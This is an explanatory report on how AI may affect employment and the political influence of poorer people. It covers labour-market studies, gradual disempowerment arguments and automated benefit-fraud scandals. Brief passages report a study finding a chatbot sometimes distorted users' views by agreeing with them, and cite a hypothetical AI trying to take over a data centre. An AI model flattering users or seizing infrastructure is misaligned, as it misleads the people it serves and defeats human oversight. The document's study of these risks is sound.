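American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, although payrolls fell by 6,000 that month, as HRD America reported in *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). That rate is low by historical standards, so AI had not put large numbers of Americans out of work.

*What is really happening to jobs?*, a policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, reports that unemployment since 2022 had risen slightly less in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI (0.77 percentage points) than in the least exposed fifth (0.85 points). These averages could hide losses in smaller groups, and economists disagree about one such group.

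#### Young workers

*No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) updates a study based on records from the payroll company ADP, which covers about one in six American workers, according to Fortune (2026). The researchers found no general job losses from AI. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the most exposed occupations between November 2022 and June 2026, while it grew by about 10% in less exposed ones. Employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the less exposed ones. A year earlier, this gap was 15%. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

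Most of the change came from companies hiring fewer young people, with little sign of extra dismissals. It was concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mainly use it to assist with their work.

Critics have suggested other causes, such as rising interest rates, remote work, and overhiring by technology companies during the pandemic. The gap remained when Brynjolfsson and colleagues accounted for interest rates and remote work, and when they left out technology firms. It also kept growing long after interest rates had peaked.

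However, accounting for education shrinks the gap, some of the trends started before many people used generative AI, and national surveys show a smaller gap than ADP's records do. SIEPR adds that, in an earlier version with more controls, the decline was not notable until 2024. AI is a more plausible cause of a decline in 2024 than in 2022, when its abilities were very limited.

#### The Danish evidence

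Research from Denmark fits less well with the idea that AI is to blame. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 highly exposed occupations, including software development, accounting and customer support. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, then compared workers who had started using AI chatbots with similar workers who had not.

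By December 2024, chatbots had made no measurable difference to average earnings or hours, and the data were precise enough to rule out an effect of more than 2%. But chatbot users were more likely to have changed occupation, and the users who changed saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than other employed people did.

Humlum and Vestergaard also found that employment of young people in exposed occupations was falling in Denmark, as in the United States, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. If AI were replacing young workers, one would expect the workplaces that had adopted it to cut back first.

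Both studies could be right. The Danish records stop in December 2024, before the much more capable systems of 2025 and 2026, and the American gap has widened since. A company might also stop hiring junior staff because it expects AI to do their work soon, even if it has not adopted any. A comparison between adopters and other companies would miss that effect. On present evidence, AI has probably reduced the hiring of some young Americans, but nobody knows by how much.

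These young workers include software developers, whose starting salaries are well above average, and customer service staff, who earn much less. Few 23-year-olds have savings, but some have parents who can support them. The study does not measure family wealth, so it can't show how many of the people who missed out on a job were poor.

#### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies had attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). That is about 5,000 a month in an economy where employers typically lay off or dismiss around 1.7 million people a month. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports only about 1,200 layoffs attributed to AI in October 2026, and lists marketing, graphic design, customer service and technology as the industries under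 most pressure.

The count could be too high or too low. SIEPR notes that some companies blame AI for layoffs they make to free money for AI investment or undo earlier over-hiring. Others may cut jobs because of AI without saying so, and a count of layoffs leaves out people whom companies never hired.

Goldman also estimates that building data centres has added 319,000 construction jobs. That is more than the number of layoffs, but a graphic designer in Chicago can't easily become an electrician in rural Virginia, and many of the new jobs will end when the buildings are finished.

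### Call centres and other outsourced work

The average risk is low in poorer countries, but AI could quickly replace outsourced office work there. India's technology and outsourcing industry employed about 5.8 million people in 2025, according to its trade association. That is only about 1% of the country's workers. The Philippine industry employed about 1.8 million people in 2024, closer to 4% of the workforce, in call centres and in offices that process bills and records for foreign companies.

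Low wages and poor infrastructure protect outsourced jobs from automation less than they protect other jobs in the same countries. Suppose an AI system can handle customers' calls for the equivalent of $5 an hour. An American bank that pays a contractor in Manila $12 an hour for each agent would save $7 an hour by switching, while a Manila shop that pays its own receptionist $2.50 an hour would lose money. An unreliable power supply in the Philippines wouldn't delay the bank either, because its AI system can run in Virginia.

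The signs of actual losses were still ambiguous in 2025. In July, Tata Consultancy Services, India's largest technology services company, announced that it would cut about 12,000 jobs, or 2% of its staff. Its chief executive blamed a skills mismatch and denied that productivity gains from AI were the reason. The Philippine industry still expected to grow. Both examples predate the better models of 2026, so they are weak evidence about what happens next.

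These workers are rarely the poorest people in their countries, but a call-centre worker's salary in Manila may also pay for a sister's schooling and a grandmother's medicine in the provinces. If the worker loses that job, relatives who never worked in an office could be among the first to go without something they need.

Kenya has a smaller industry, and some of its workers have less secure jobs. *Time* magazine reported in 2023 that workers in Nairobi who had labelled abusive text for OpenAI took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour. When their employer, Sama, ended the contract eight months early, some moved to lower-paid tasks and others lost their jobs. AI did not replace them, but the episode shows how little protection such workers have when a foreign contract ends.

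Countries that have few of these jobs may also lose future income, though layoff counts would not show this loss. Several Asian countries grew richer by exporting goods and services that needed many workers, and poorer countries in Africa had hoped to do the same as wages rose in Asia. If AI and robots do the work instead, a young person in Malawi may never get a job that someone of the same age in Manila could have had ten years earlier.

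### Are the people who lose most also the poorest?

The first people to lose income to AI are mostly not poor. The jobs most exposed to AI pay above-average wages and are more common in rich countries. The clearest early losses are among young people looking for office work. In rich countries, the main exception is customer service staff.

Low-wage workers could become more exposed to job loss as robots improve. In a November 2026 forecast covering both physical and office work, the consultancy McKinsey estimated that about 11 million Americans may have to change occupation completely by 2035. The risk is 7.6 times as high for people on low wages as for people on high ones, according to Gioino (2026), who reports both figures in *Black and Latino workers are about 20% likelier than White workers*.

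McKinsey expects race to matter less than pay. It projects that automation will take over about 21% of all working hours, with little difference between racial groups. It expects employers to need fewer people for 40% of the automated hours among Black workers and 37% among white workers. That works out to a loss of about 8.4% of all hours for Black workers and 7.8% for white workers. The gap is larger for changes of occupation, with Black and Latino workers about 20% more likely than white workers to need a new one.

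These numbers depend on McKinsey's assumptions about what robots will be able to do and how quickly companies will buy them, so they are weaker evidence than measurements of what has already happened. Low-paid workers do seem to share McKinsey's worry. Groundwork Collaborative's *AI at Work* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,533 people in the American workforce, in which 10% of those who earned under $50,000 expected AI to replace their jobs, compared with 5% of high earners.

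The case that poor people will suffer most from automation is stronger than the case that they will suffer first. Low-paid factory workers lost more to Chinese imports than their better-paid colleagues did. McKinsey estimates that, among workers who need a new occupation, only about 10% of those earning less than $38,000 could move into a growing job without a pay cut or much retraining, compared with almost 40% of those in the top wage bracket. Poor people also lack the savings that make months without work easier to survive.

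Those months may be getting longer. Goldman Sachs found in October 2026 that finding a new job was taking about five weeks longer, with workers aged 35 and over affected most (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*). For a secretary who earned $900 a week, five more weeks of searching means $4,500 in lost wages. A manager might cover that from savings, while the secretary might have to borrow. If older workers do suffer most after losing a job, AI resembles the telephone switches in this respect, though so far it seems to have reduced job openings more for the young.

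People who lose their jobs can also lose a sense of purpose and the company of colleagues. Jacobs surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India and found that a fifth of workers would keep their jobs even if offered 120% of their salary to stop. The share was almost the same for people on low incomes (21%) and high incomes (22%). These non-financial losses may therefore hurt rich and poor about equally, but the poor would also have to worry about paying rent.

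Workers who lose their jobs to AI could fare much worse if the layoffs come in a recession. Goldman's economists expect AI to displace about one in 11 American workers, and they think many of the layoffs will come in a recession because companies have tended to put off automation until downturns (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). Telephone automation did more lasting damage where the Depression had left few other jobs. In a recession, a clerk who lost a job to AI would compete with people laid off for other reasons, and those with the least money would have to take the first work they found.

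## Who would lose influence first as AI replaces people in the economy and the state?

A worker who is easy to replace loses influence before losing any pay, because the employer no longer worries about a threat to quit. In the gradual disempowerment argument, the same point applies to whole societies. Governments and companies treat people tolerably well partly because they need them, and AI could remove that need.

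### Why institutions have needed people

People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also influence them without trying, because companies need staff and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and even a dictator needs police officers who will follow orders. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. Their argument comes down to five steps:

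1. Economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well, but largely because they depend on people's work, taxes and cooperation.
2. Organisations that replace people with better and cheaper AI outcompete those that don't, so even reluctant ones have to follow.
3. Once the leaders of these organisations need people less, they have less reason to give them what they want.
4. Losses in one area cause losses in others. Companies that have grown rich from AI, for example, can lobby against laws that would protect workers.
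5. Eventually people have too little influence left to reverse the change.

Schools and police forces show how the third step might work. Governments built public schools partly because they wanted skilled workers and motivated soldiers. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine point out in their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* that if AI does the skilled work, a finance minister has less reason to pay for schools, even if most parents would still prefer a human teacher. In policing, an officer may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes neighbours, whereas an armed drone would refuse only if someone had designed it to.

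That step is also the easiest to doubt. Rich democracies spend roughly 8% of national income on pensions for people who mostly no longer work. Pensioners get this money because they vote and because younger workers expect to grow old too, so economic usefulness is not the only thing that protects people. But the money comes largely from taxes on workers, so pensions don't show what would happen if hardly anyone worked.

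### Richer, but with less say

Under relative disempowerment, people would lose influence but still live comfortably. Kulveit and colleagues think absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs, could happen even in a growing economy, if AI companies outbid people for land and energy or if businesses stopped making goods for customers with little to spend. Some things might still be very cheap, so a family unable to pay the rent could have unlimited entertainment.

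Kulveit and colleagues write mostly about humanity as a whole, which can hide large differences between people. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise scores human influence from 0 to 1 without specifying how it would be divided among people. A middling score could describe a world in which everyone has some influence, or one in which a small minority has nearly all the influence humans still hold.

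The kind of disempowerment a person faced would probably depend on what they owned. Most people live on wages, on income from property, or on support from relatives or the government. If wages disappeared, a family with shares and a house would still have an income and somewhere to live. A family that owned nothing would have to rely on relatives or the government, and its relatives might have lost their wages too. The poorer half of American households own about 1% of household-owned shares, so few of them could live on investments.

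Growth could still leave these people better off than they are now. Suppose workers receive $60 of every $100 an economy produces, and owners of capital receive the other $40. AI then makes the economy ten times as large but cuts the workers' share to 4%. Workers now receive $40 of the $1,000 total, a third less than before. If the government taxes the owners' $960 at 10% and gives the money to workers, the workers end up with $136, more than twice what they started with. But their share of the economy has fallen from 60% to 13.6%, and most of their income depends on the tax.

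The objection is correct that growth could make the poor richer, but people without capital would depend on a government that no longer needed them.

Workers could be at risk even while their wages are rising. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise while AI automates the first tasks but collapse before it automates the last ones.

Workers' share of American income has been shrinking for decades. Employees' pay and benefits now make up about half of gross domestic income, the total that everyone in the economy earns. A fall of one percentage point in that share moves roughly $300 billion a year away from employees, or nearly $2,000 each.

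Kulveit and colleagues give a figure of about 60%, which they describe as remarkably stable for over a century. Their measure also counts some of the income of self-employed people, so the ten-point difference between the two figures does not show a decline. The employees' share began to fall around 1970, long before AI could have had much effect. That share is a useful warning sign, but it can't show how much of any recent fall AI caused or which workers lost influence.

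### Do governments with oil money neglect their people?

Oil-rich countries are the closest existing example of governments that can manage without their people's taxes. Political scientists call a country whose government lives mainly on income from a resource a rentier state. Drago and Laine expect AI to create similar governments, and they suggest watching for this in the share of government revenue that comes from taxes on AI companies and their customers. In 2022, company taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If the share from AI approached those oil levels, governments would have less financial reason to look after workers.

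There is good evidence that oil helps autocrats stay in power. Ross's *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (2015) reviewed hundreds of studies and found that no country with more oil and gas income than Mexico had successfully become democratic since 1960. It also linked oil to some kinds of corruption and, in low- and middle-income countries, to violent conflict, particularly where the oil lies under the land of marginalised ethnic groups.

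Some researchers dispute that oil income harms democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found no harm after allowing for lasting differences between countries. Ranjit Lall filled gaps in the data statistically and did find harm, but only for the period after many governments nationalised their oil industries in the 1970s and took control of the income.

This detail weakens the comparison with AI, because most AI income goes to private companies that governments can tax but don't own. The danger may be greater where the state owns the AI. The Gulf monarchies are one place to watch. All six have national AI strategies, and according to the Middle East Institute (2026), they are betting on AI as their next source of wealth.

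Oil seems to affect who holds power more reliably than it affects economic growth. *Natural Resources and Economic Growth* (Havranek, Horvath and Zeynalov, 2015) found that about 40% of papers reported that resources harmed growth, 40% reported no effect and 20% reported a benefit, and concluded that overall support for a resource curse was weak. *The Paradox of Plenty* (Dauvin and Guerreiro, 2016) combined 69 studies and found a "soft curse" in developing countries.

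Ordinary people's lives also differ widely between oil states. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both earned just over $8,000 per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and each had a single autocratic ruler for decades. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, claims that most citizens of countries such as Oman live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

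Fear of revolt may explain why some oil states spend more on welfare than others. Eibl and Hertog (2024) argue in *From Rents to Welfare* that rulers of oil states pay for welfare when they face movements that want to overthrow the system. They studied Oman in the 1960s and 1970s, when its rulers faced a rebellion, and then tested the idea on other countries. Norway, by contrast, was already a stable democracy with a competent civil service when it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen.

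AI could close off the Omani path. Drago and Laine expect AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones to make revolts much easier to prevent, so rulers would have less reason to fear them. That would matter most to poor people in autocracies, who can't vote their rulers out. People in established democracies would have more protection, but their governments can still cut payments to them. Alaska has paid residents a share of its oil fund's earnings every year since 1982, but the governor cut the payment by about half in 2016, when oil income fell.

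The Gulf states also suggest that being needed doesn't always protect people. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of the population and do most of the work, yet they have few political rights. Citizens do much less of the work but receive generous benefits. Citizenship seems to matter at least as much as economic usefulness. A jobless person in a country that collects taxes on AI might therefore do better than a skilled worker in a country that doesn't.

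### When the income moves abroad

A hypothetical country exports $10 billion of services a year, such as answering calls and keeping accounts for foreign companies. Wages make up $7 billion of this, and the government taxes them at 20%, which raises $1.4 billion. If AI systems in another country take over half the work, workers lose $3.5 billion in wages and the government loses $0.7 billion in revenue, just as more people need its help.

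The government may be unable to tax the AI provider's profits to make up the loss. A country can usually tax a foreign company's profits only if the company has a presence there, such as an office. Some countries also tax digital sales to local users, but these customers are abroad too. If an American bank replaces a call centre in Manila with an American AI system, the buyer and the seller are both outside the Philippines.

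The customers' government could gain as much tax revenue as the exporting country's government loses. Suppose the customers pay $1.5 billion for AI that replaces the $3.5 billion of wages. Their profit rises by $2 billion, and a 25% tax on that raises $0.5 billion. If the AI company makes a profit of $0.8 billion on the sale, the same tax raises another $0.2 billion. The total is $0.7 billion, the same amount the exporting country's government lost. Real companies would avoid some of the tax and pass on some of the savings in lower prices, so the two amounts would not match exactly.

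If the displaced workers had lived in the customers' country, its government would have collected $0.7 billion in profit taxes, offsetting the $0.7 billion it lost in wage taxes. It could then have afforded to support the workers, and they could have voted for politicians who promised to do so. Because they live in the exporting country, they can't vote in the country that receives the money.

The Argument's *We may miss the sweatshops* applies a similar worry to economic development. Almost every country that has grown rich since Britain's industrial revolution started by making textiles, and the later ones relied on customers in countries that were already rich. Both sides gained from this trade, which gave rich countries a reason to deal with poor ones. If machines could make the goods more cheaply, poor countries might have little left to sell but minerals, and whoever controlled the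 government could keep the proceeds. Rich countries would also have less reason to admit immigrants.

Voters in rich countries might share the gains from AI with each other, but they have seldom supported large transfers abroad. Foreign aid is only about 0.3% of rich countries' national income. Poor countries could therefore lose influence over rich ones even if AI made the world much wealthier overall.

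This prediction depends on robots doing factory work for less than some of the world's lowest wages, and the article offers little evidence that this will happen soon. Cloth is hard for machines to handle, so garment workers may keep their jobs longer than call-centre staff. The article also grants that cheap AI could improve schools, health care and government in poor countries and help local firms sell more at home. Those gains could be large, but they would not give a poor country the same bargaining power as exports that rich countries want.

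### Would everyone lose power, or only most people?

Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought accepts that AI could leave most people with little influence but doubts that this would happen to everyone. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he points out that if AI did all the work, the income would still go to the people who owned the AI. They could have AI systems invest for them, and governments could tax anything the systems earned for themselves. The few people who run the leading states and AI companies would also have strong reasons to stop a process that threatened their power. Davidson guesses that a future in which everyone loses power despite AI being aligned is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

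Kulveit and others replied that ownership may not protect people for long. Property is worth something only while a state enforces the owner's rights, and owners can fall behind when an economy changes quickly, as Britain's landed aristocracy did during the industrial revolution. Officials still collect British taxes in the king's name, but he has little say over how the government spends them. Another commenter objected that it took revolts and executions to remove kings from power.

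One commenter replied that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Another answered that this restriction would concentrate economic power among those allowed to invest.

Both sides expect people who own nothing to lose influence. They differ mainly over whether a small elite would keep its influence. The answer would still matter to the poor, because such an elite might be generous, or others might overthrow it.

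A worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. If everyone lived on investments or state payments, everyone would be as vulnerable as the pensioner, and people without savings would have nothing to fall back on if the state payments stopped.

Davidson suggests that governments could use taxes on AI to give everyone a sum to invest, and let people spend only the returns. This would give capital to people who have none and make them less dependent on the government's annual budget. A government would still have to set up the scheme and leave the money alone afterwards.

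People might also resist before they lost their influence. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička objects that gradual scenarios include plenty of feedback that worsens the danger but none that slows it. Hollywood writers, for example, went on strike for almost five months in 2023 and won limits on studios' use of AI. But they had a strong union, and studios still needed them. A street trader or a freelance data labeller would have much less chance of bringing a business to a halt.

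### Who hands over decisions to chatbots?

People can also lose influence over their own decisions, even if AI doesn't replace them at work. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that might give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgments with the chatbot's, or lead them to act against their own values.

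This kind of disempowerment is more personal, but the researchers, two of whom also worked on the gradual disempowerment paper, see a connection between the two. People who rely heavily on AI may outcompete those who don't. If so, more of the work that shapes the economy and culture could reflect values that the people credited with it don't hold.

Severe problems were rare. Claude might have seriously distorted the user's view of reality in about one conversation in 1,300, most often by agreeing with what the user already believed. Moderate or severe problems of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and fewer than 1% of those about software. Some users immediately regretted sending partners or relatives messages that Claude had written. Yet users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm higher than average, so a company that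 aimed only to please its users might make the problem worse.

About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. Among users with moderate or severe vulnerability, isolation, relationship trouble and poor mental health were the most common difficulties. Money, housing and physical health came up less often, though some faced a financial emergency or the loss of their home. Potentially disempowering conversations were more common among vulnerable users.

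The study does not report users' incomes, so it can't show whether poor people were more at risk. Poverty and mental illness often go together, but a lonely lawyer could be as vulnerable as an unemployed cleaner. The study also leaves out people who can't get online. The rates are rough, too. The classifier came within one level of human raters more than 95% of the time, but that is a fairly lenient test on a four-level scale.

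### Who has the most influence to lose?

If influence comes from being needed at work, well-paid employees have the most to lose. Drago and Laine give the example of Silicon Valley companies that offer engineers high salaries, free meals and a laundry service because the engineers could easily leave for a rival. Someone who has been out of work for years has no employer to bargain with. Since current AI mostly affects office jobs, salaried workers may also lose this kind of influence first.

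The table applies the same reasoning to several groups.

| Group | Main sources of influence now | What might change first |
|---|---|---|
| Large shareholders in AI companies | Ownership | Their income and influence grow |
| Office workers in exposed jobs | Skills that employers need, taxes and votes | Threats to quit or strike carry less weight |
| Cleaners, builders and carers | Work that AI can't yet do, and votes | Little, until robots improve or office workers compete for their jobs |
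| People outside paid work | Votes, protest, and help from relatives and campaigners | Little directly, but their allies lose influence |
| Workers who serve foreign customers | Wages low enough to attract foreign companies | Customers leave, and profits go to countries where the workers can't vote |

Low-paid manual workers could even gain influence for a while if AI made everything except their work cheap. That would depend on how many displaced office workers competed for those jobs. Migrants might lose influence early, because employers with plenty of local applicants would have less reason to campaign for open borders.

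People outside paid work have little bargaining power themselves, but they benefit from the bargaining power of workers. Disabled people depend on the taxes and votes of those who work, and unemployed people depend on benefits that trade unions helped to win. If workers lost influence, these groups could lose support even if their own circumstances didn't change, and most would have less to fall back on than the workers.

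Benefits might also become more generous once the middle class needed them. In spring 2020, when tens of millions of Americans lost their jobs within weeks, Congress added $600 a week to unemployment payments for about four months. A slow loss of office jobs might not create the same urgency, and workers in other countries would have no vote on the matter.

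## Would harm to people with little voice be noticed in time?

People without influence may still get help if someone with influence notices what is happening to them. Much thinking about AI risk assumes that someone would notice, and that an early, limited disaster would frighten governments into acting before a worse one. People who work on AI safety call such an event a warning shot. *What is a "warning shot"?* traces the term to a 2019 article by the researcher Paul Christiano and gives the example of an AI system that tries to take over a data centre but fails before it does much harm.

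The essayist Gwern argues that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". One person may see an incident as a sign of worse to come, while another sees it as a small bug that engineers can easily fix. To draw either conclusion, people have to know that someone was hurt and that AI was involved, and they are less likely to know this if the victims have little voice.

Several governments have used computers to accuse large numbers of benefit claimants of fraud or overpayment, which makes benefit offices a good test of whether harm to people with little voice is noticed in time. Three of the best-documented cases come from Australia, the Netherlands and the American state of Michigan, where courts, watchdogs and a free press make complaints more likely to be heard than in most of the world. The computers mostly applied simple rules, so these cases are better evidence about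 institutions than about AI.

### Robodebt

Australian unemployment and student benefits depend on how much a person earns each fortnight. From 2015 the Department of Human Services compared claimants' reported earnings with tax records, which often gave only a yearly total. If a claimant did not explain a difference, a computer program spread the total evenly over the fortnights and calculated a debt. The scheme became known as Robodebt.

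Suppose a woman has no work for 13 fortnights, claims benefits correctly, and then earns $2,000 in each of the next 13. She earns $26,000 that year, an average of $1,000 a fortnight. The program would treat her as if she had earned $1,000 in each fortnight she was out of work, and the department would demand some of her benefits back.

A royal commission investigated the scheme, and Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) reprints its overview. Before Robodebt, staff reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year and could ask employers for details. Robodebt covered 866,857 discrepancies from its first three tax years alone and left claimants to disprove the debts. Some needed payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for six months. The letters left out the compliance team's phone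 number so people would have to respond online. In trials in 2015, only about 40% of people made contact. The department could take the money from people's benefits or tax refunds, and it used debt collectors.

Under the Robodebt scheme, the Australian government raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. Not everyone paid, and The New Daily (2023) puts the amount wrongly recovered at more than $750 million, from 381,000 people. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* gives a broader count of more than 500,000 victims. The commission also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

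The first warning came in late 2014, before the scheme began, when government lawyers advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet a few months later did not mention averaging. By the end of 2016 the scheme faced heavy public criticism. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, looked into it and found in April 2017 that it complied with the law.

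The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman and that another had misled colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet proposal. The Commission referred neither official for prosecution, partly because their key admissions could not be used in a criminal trial.

Some claimants won at a tribunal, which repeatedly rejected averaging. But the tribunal did not publish those decisions and the department did not appeal against them, so each victory helped only one person. In 2019 legal aid lawyers took test cases to the Federal Court. The government's chief legal adviser warned in September that the method was unlawful, and in November ministers announced that they would stop relying on averages alone. This was almost five years after the first legal warning and nearly three years after the public outcry.

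### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office paid parents a childcare allowance and checked many of the claims afterwards. From 2013 it made more use of a statistical model trained on past applications to predict which new ones were likely to contain errors. Staff then checked the applications the model selected. One of the model's inputs was whether applicants were Dutch citizens, and the country's data protection authority later found its use discriminatory.

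The model was only one part of the problem. According to *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the Dutch House of Representatives' inquiry report, officials also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they suspected a childcare provider. They reclaimed the entire year's allowance for any error, such as a missing signature.

If a family received €12,000 in allowances but failed to pay €300 of its own share of the costs, the tax office would demand all €12,000 back. If officials also decided that the parents had acted with malice or gross negligence, the family could not get a repayment plan based on its income and had to pay €500 a month for two years. Parents who fell behind could lose their cars or homes. Poorer families received larger allowances, so they generally faced the largest demands.

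Between 2012 and 2019, officials labelled some 25,000 to 35,000 people as malicious or grossly negligent. A later check of a random sample found that 94% of the labels were unjustified by 2020 standards.

The total number of victims is disputed. About 44,000 people have received compensation, but NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) reports that a newspaper investigation found at least 20,000 of them were not victims. The finance ministry did not explicitly deny this, and said it could not give a number without reassessing every file. If the newspaper is right, at most about 24,000 of those compensated were victims.

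In late 2012 officials warned the responsible minister about the consequences of reclaiming such a large amount in one case. A year later parents began writing to another minister. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman described how the tax office had treated 232 families and recommended compensation. The following month the government told parliament there was no evidence of unnecessary suffering, an answer that the minister who gave it later called idiotic.

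For years ministers treated such complaints as isolated cases, and the highest administrative court upheld the repayment rule. Journalists and members of parliament kept asking questions. In October 2019 the court reversed its position, and the government abandoned the rule that December. The scandal brought down the cabinet in January 2021 (DutchNews, 2023). *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (DutchNews, 2024) describes a couple who were still trying to get their children back from foster care.

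The same government acted quickly against benefit fraud. In spring 2013 Dutch media exposed a Bulgarian gang that had used fake addresses to claim benefits. By June the tax office had a new anti-fraud team and the prime minister was chairing a committee of ministers on fraud. That summer officials planned to spend €25 million on extra checks and to recover the money by paying out less in benefits. A second inquiry concluded that MPs and the press had created hype about fraud, according to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). Public attention turned to the benefits system years before the harm to parents was noticed, and at first that attention made things worse for them.

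### Michigan's MiDAS

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS to look for differences between employers' wage records and people's benefit claims. When it found one, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. According to *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, a case in the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, anyone who didn't reply within 10 days online, or 14 days by post, received an automatic finding of fraud. So did people who chose certain multiple-choice answers, even if they said they had not meant to give false information.

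Many questionnaires went to old addresses or to online accounts that people had stopped checking once they no longer claimed benefits. Patti Jo Cahoo, one of the people who sued, did not answer hers. She had deleted some of the agency's emails because she was no longer claiming. The agency demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a $28,380 penalty, and she later filed for bankruptcy. In other cases the agency seized tax refunds or part of people's wages.

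The state eventually reviewed 62,784 cases in which people had not appealed. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results:

| How the agency reached the original finding | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

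About 44,000 fraud findings were reversed, or 70% of the total. Most of these people had been overpaid but had not tried to cheat. The 93% figure that critics often quote comes from an earlier review of 22,427 cases, as Michigan Building Trades (2017) explains.

One of the agency's own lawyers testified that he had advised against the rules for finding fraud, though according to a later ruling in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, it is unclear when he did so and whom he told. In April 2015 a legal advocacy group and the United Auto Workers union sued the agency, as Michigan Public (2015) reported. That month the backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 cases, according to FOX 17 (2016). In August the agency's director switched off the automatic fraud decisions after staff told her the system was finding fraud too often.

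The automatic decisions lasted 22 months, a much shorter time than the Australian and Dutch practices. The lawsuit may have helped end them, though the director credits her staff. The victims were also unusual among benefit claimants, because they had recently had jobs and a powerful union was willing to support them.

Compensation took much longer. The state agreed in 2022 to pay $20 million, and a court approved the settlement in January 2024, more than eight years after the switch-off. It covered only about 3,000 people (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). A ruling on time limits had excluded anyone whose money the agency first took before March 2015 (State of Michigan, 2022).

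### How much of this carries over to present AI?

None of these systems resembled a modern language model. Robodebt relied on division, and MiDAS followed a fixed set of yes-or-no rules, which is why the judge in Cahoo's case called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". The Dutch model did learn from data, but it only chose which files to check, and officials made the harshest decisions.

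Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argue that harms like the Dutch one share some causes with a possible AI catastrophe. One is that developers don't know how to make AI systems reliably do what they intend. Another is that organisations under pressure to save money or beat competitors use AI too hastily and face few consequences. The second cause fits all three scandals, but the first fits less well because Robodebt and MiDAS did roughly what officials had designed them to do.

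The economics do apply to AI. Computers made it very cheap to accuse people, but people still needed time, documents and often a lawyer to defend themselves. A government that expected to save money by recovering debts also had a reason not to look closely at whether people owed them, and better AI wouldn't change that incentive.

Current AI could avoid some of the old mistakes. A language model could read a claimant's payslips or detect that she works only during the harvest, and it could help her write an appeal. But its mistakes might be harder to prove. A lawyer can see what is wrong with dividing a year's income by 26, while nobody may be able to explain why a neural network flagged a particular family. Human review may not be enough either. Michigan reversed almost half of the fraud findings that investigators had been involved in.

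### Do distant victims get attention?

The people in these scandals at least lived in the same country as the officials and journalists who could help them. Eisensee and Strömberg (2007), in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, studied how American attention affects help for people abroad. For about 5,000 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002, they checked whether each had appeared on American television news and whether the United States had sent relief.

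Worse disasters tend to get both more news coverage and more relief, so a simple comparison would not show whether coverage causes relief. Eisensee and Strömberg therefore looked at what else was in the news. They measured how much time the evening broadcasts gave to their top three stories, and noted whether the Olympic Games were on. The Games do not change how much damage a disaster does, so if the United States is less likely to help during them, the likely reason is that they push the disaster off the news.

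They found that a disaster during the Olympics needed about three times as many deaths as one on an ordinary day to have the same chance of American relief. A disaster on the busiest news days needed about six times as many as one on the quietest. A disaster in Africa had to kill about 40 times as many people as a similar one in eastern Europe to have the same chance of appearing on the news.

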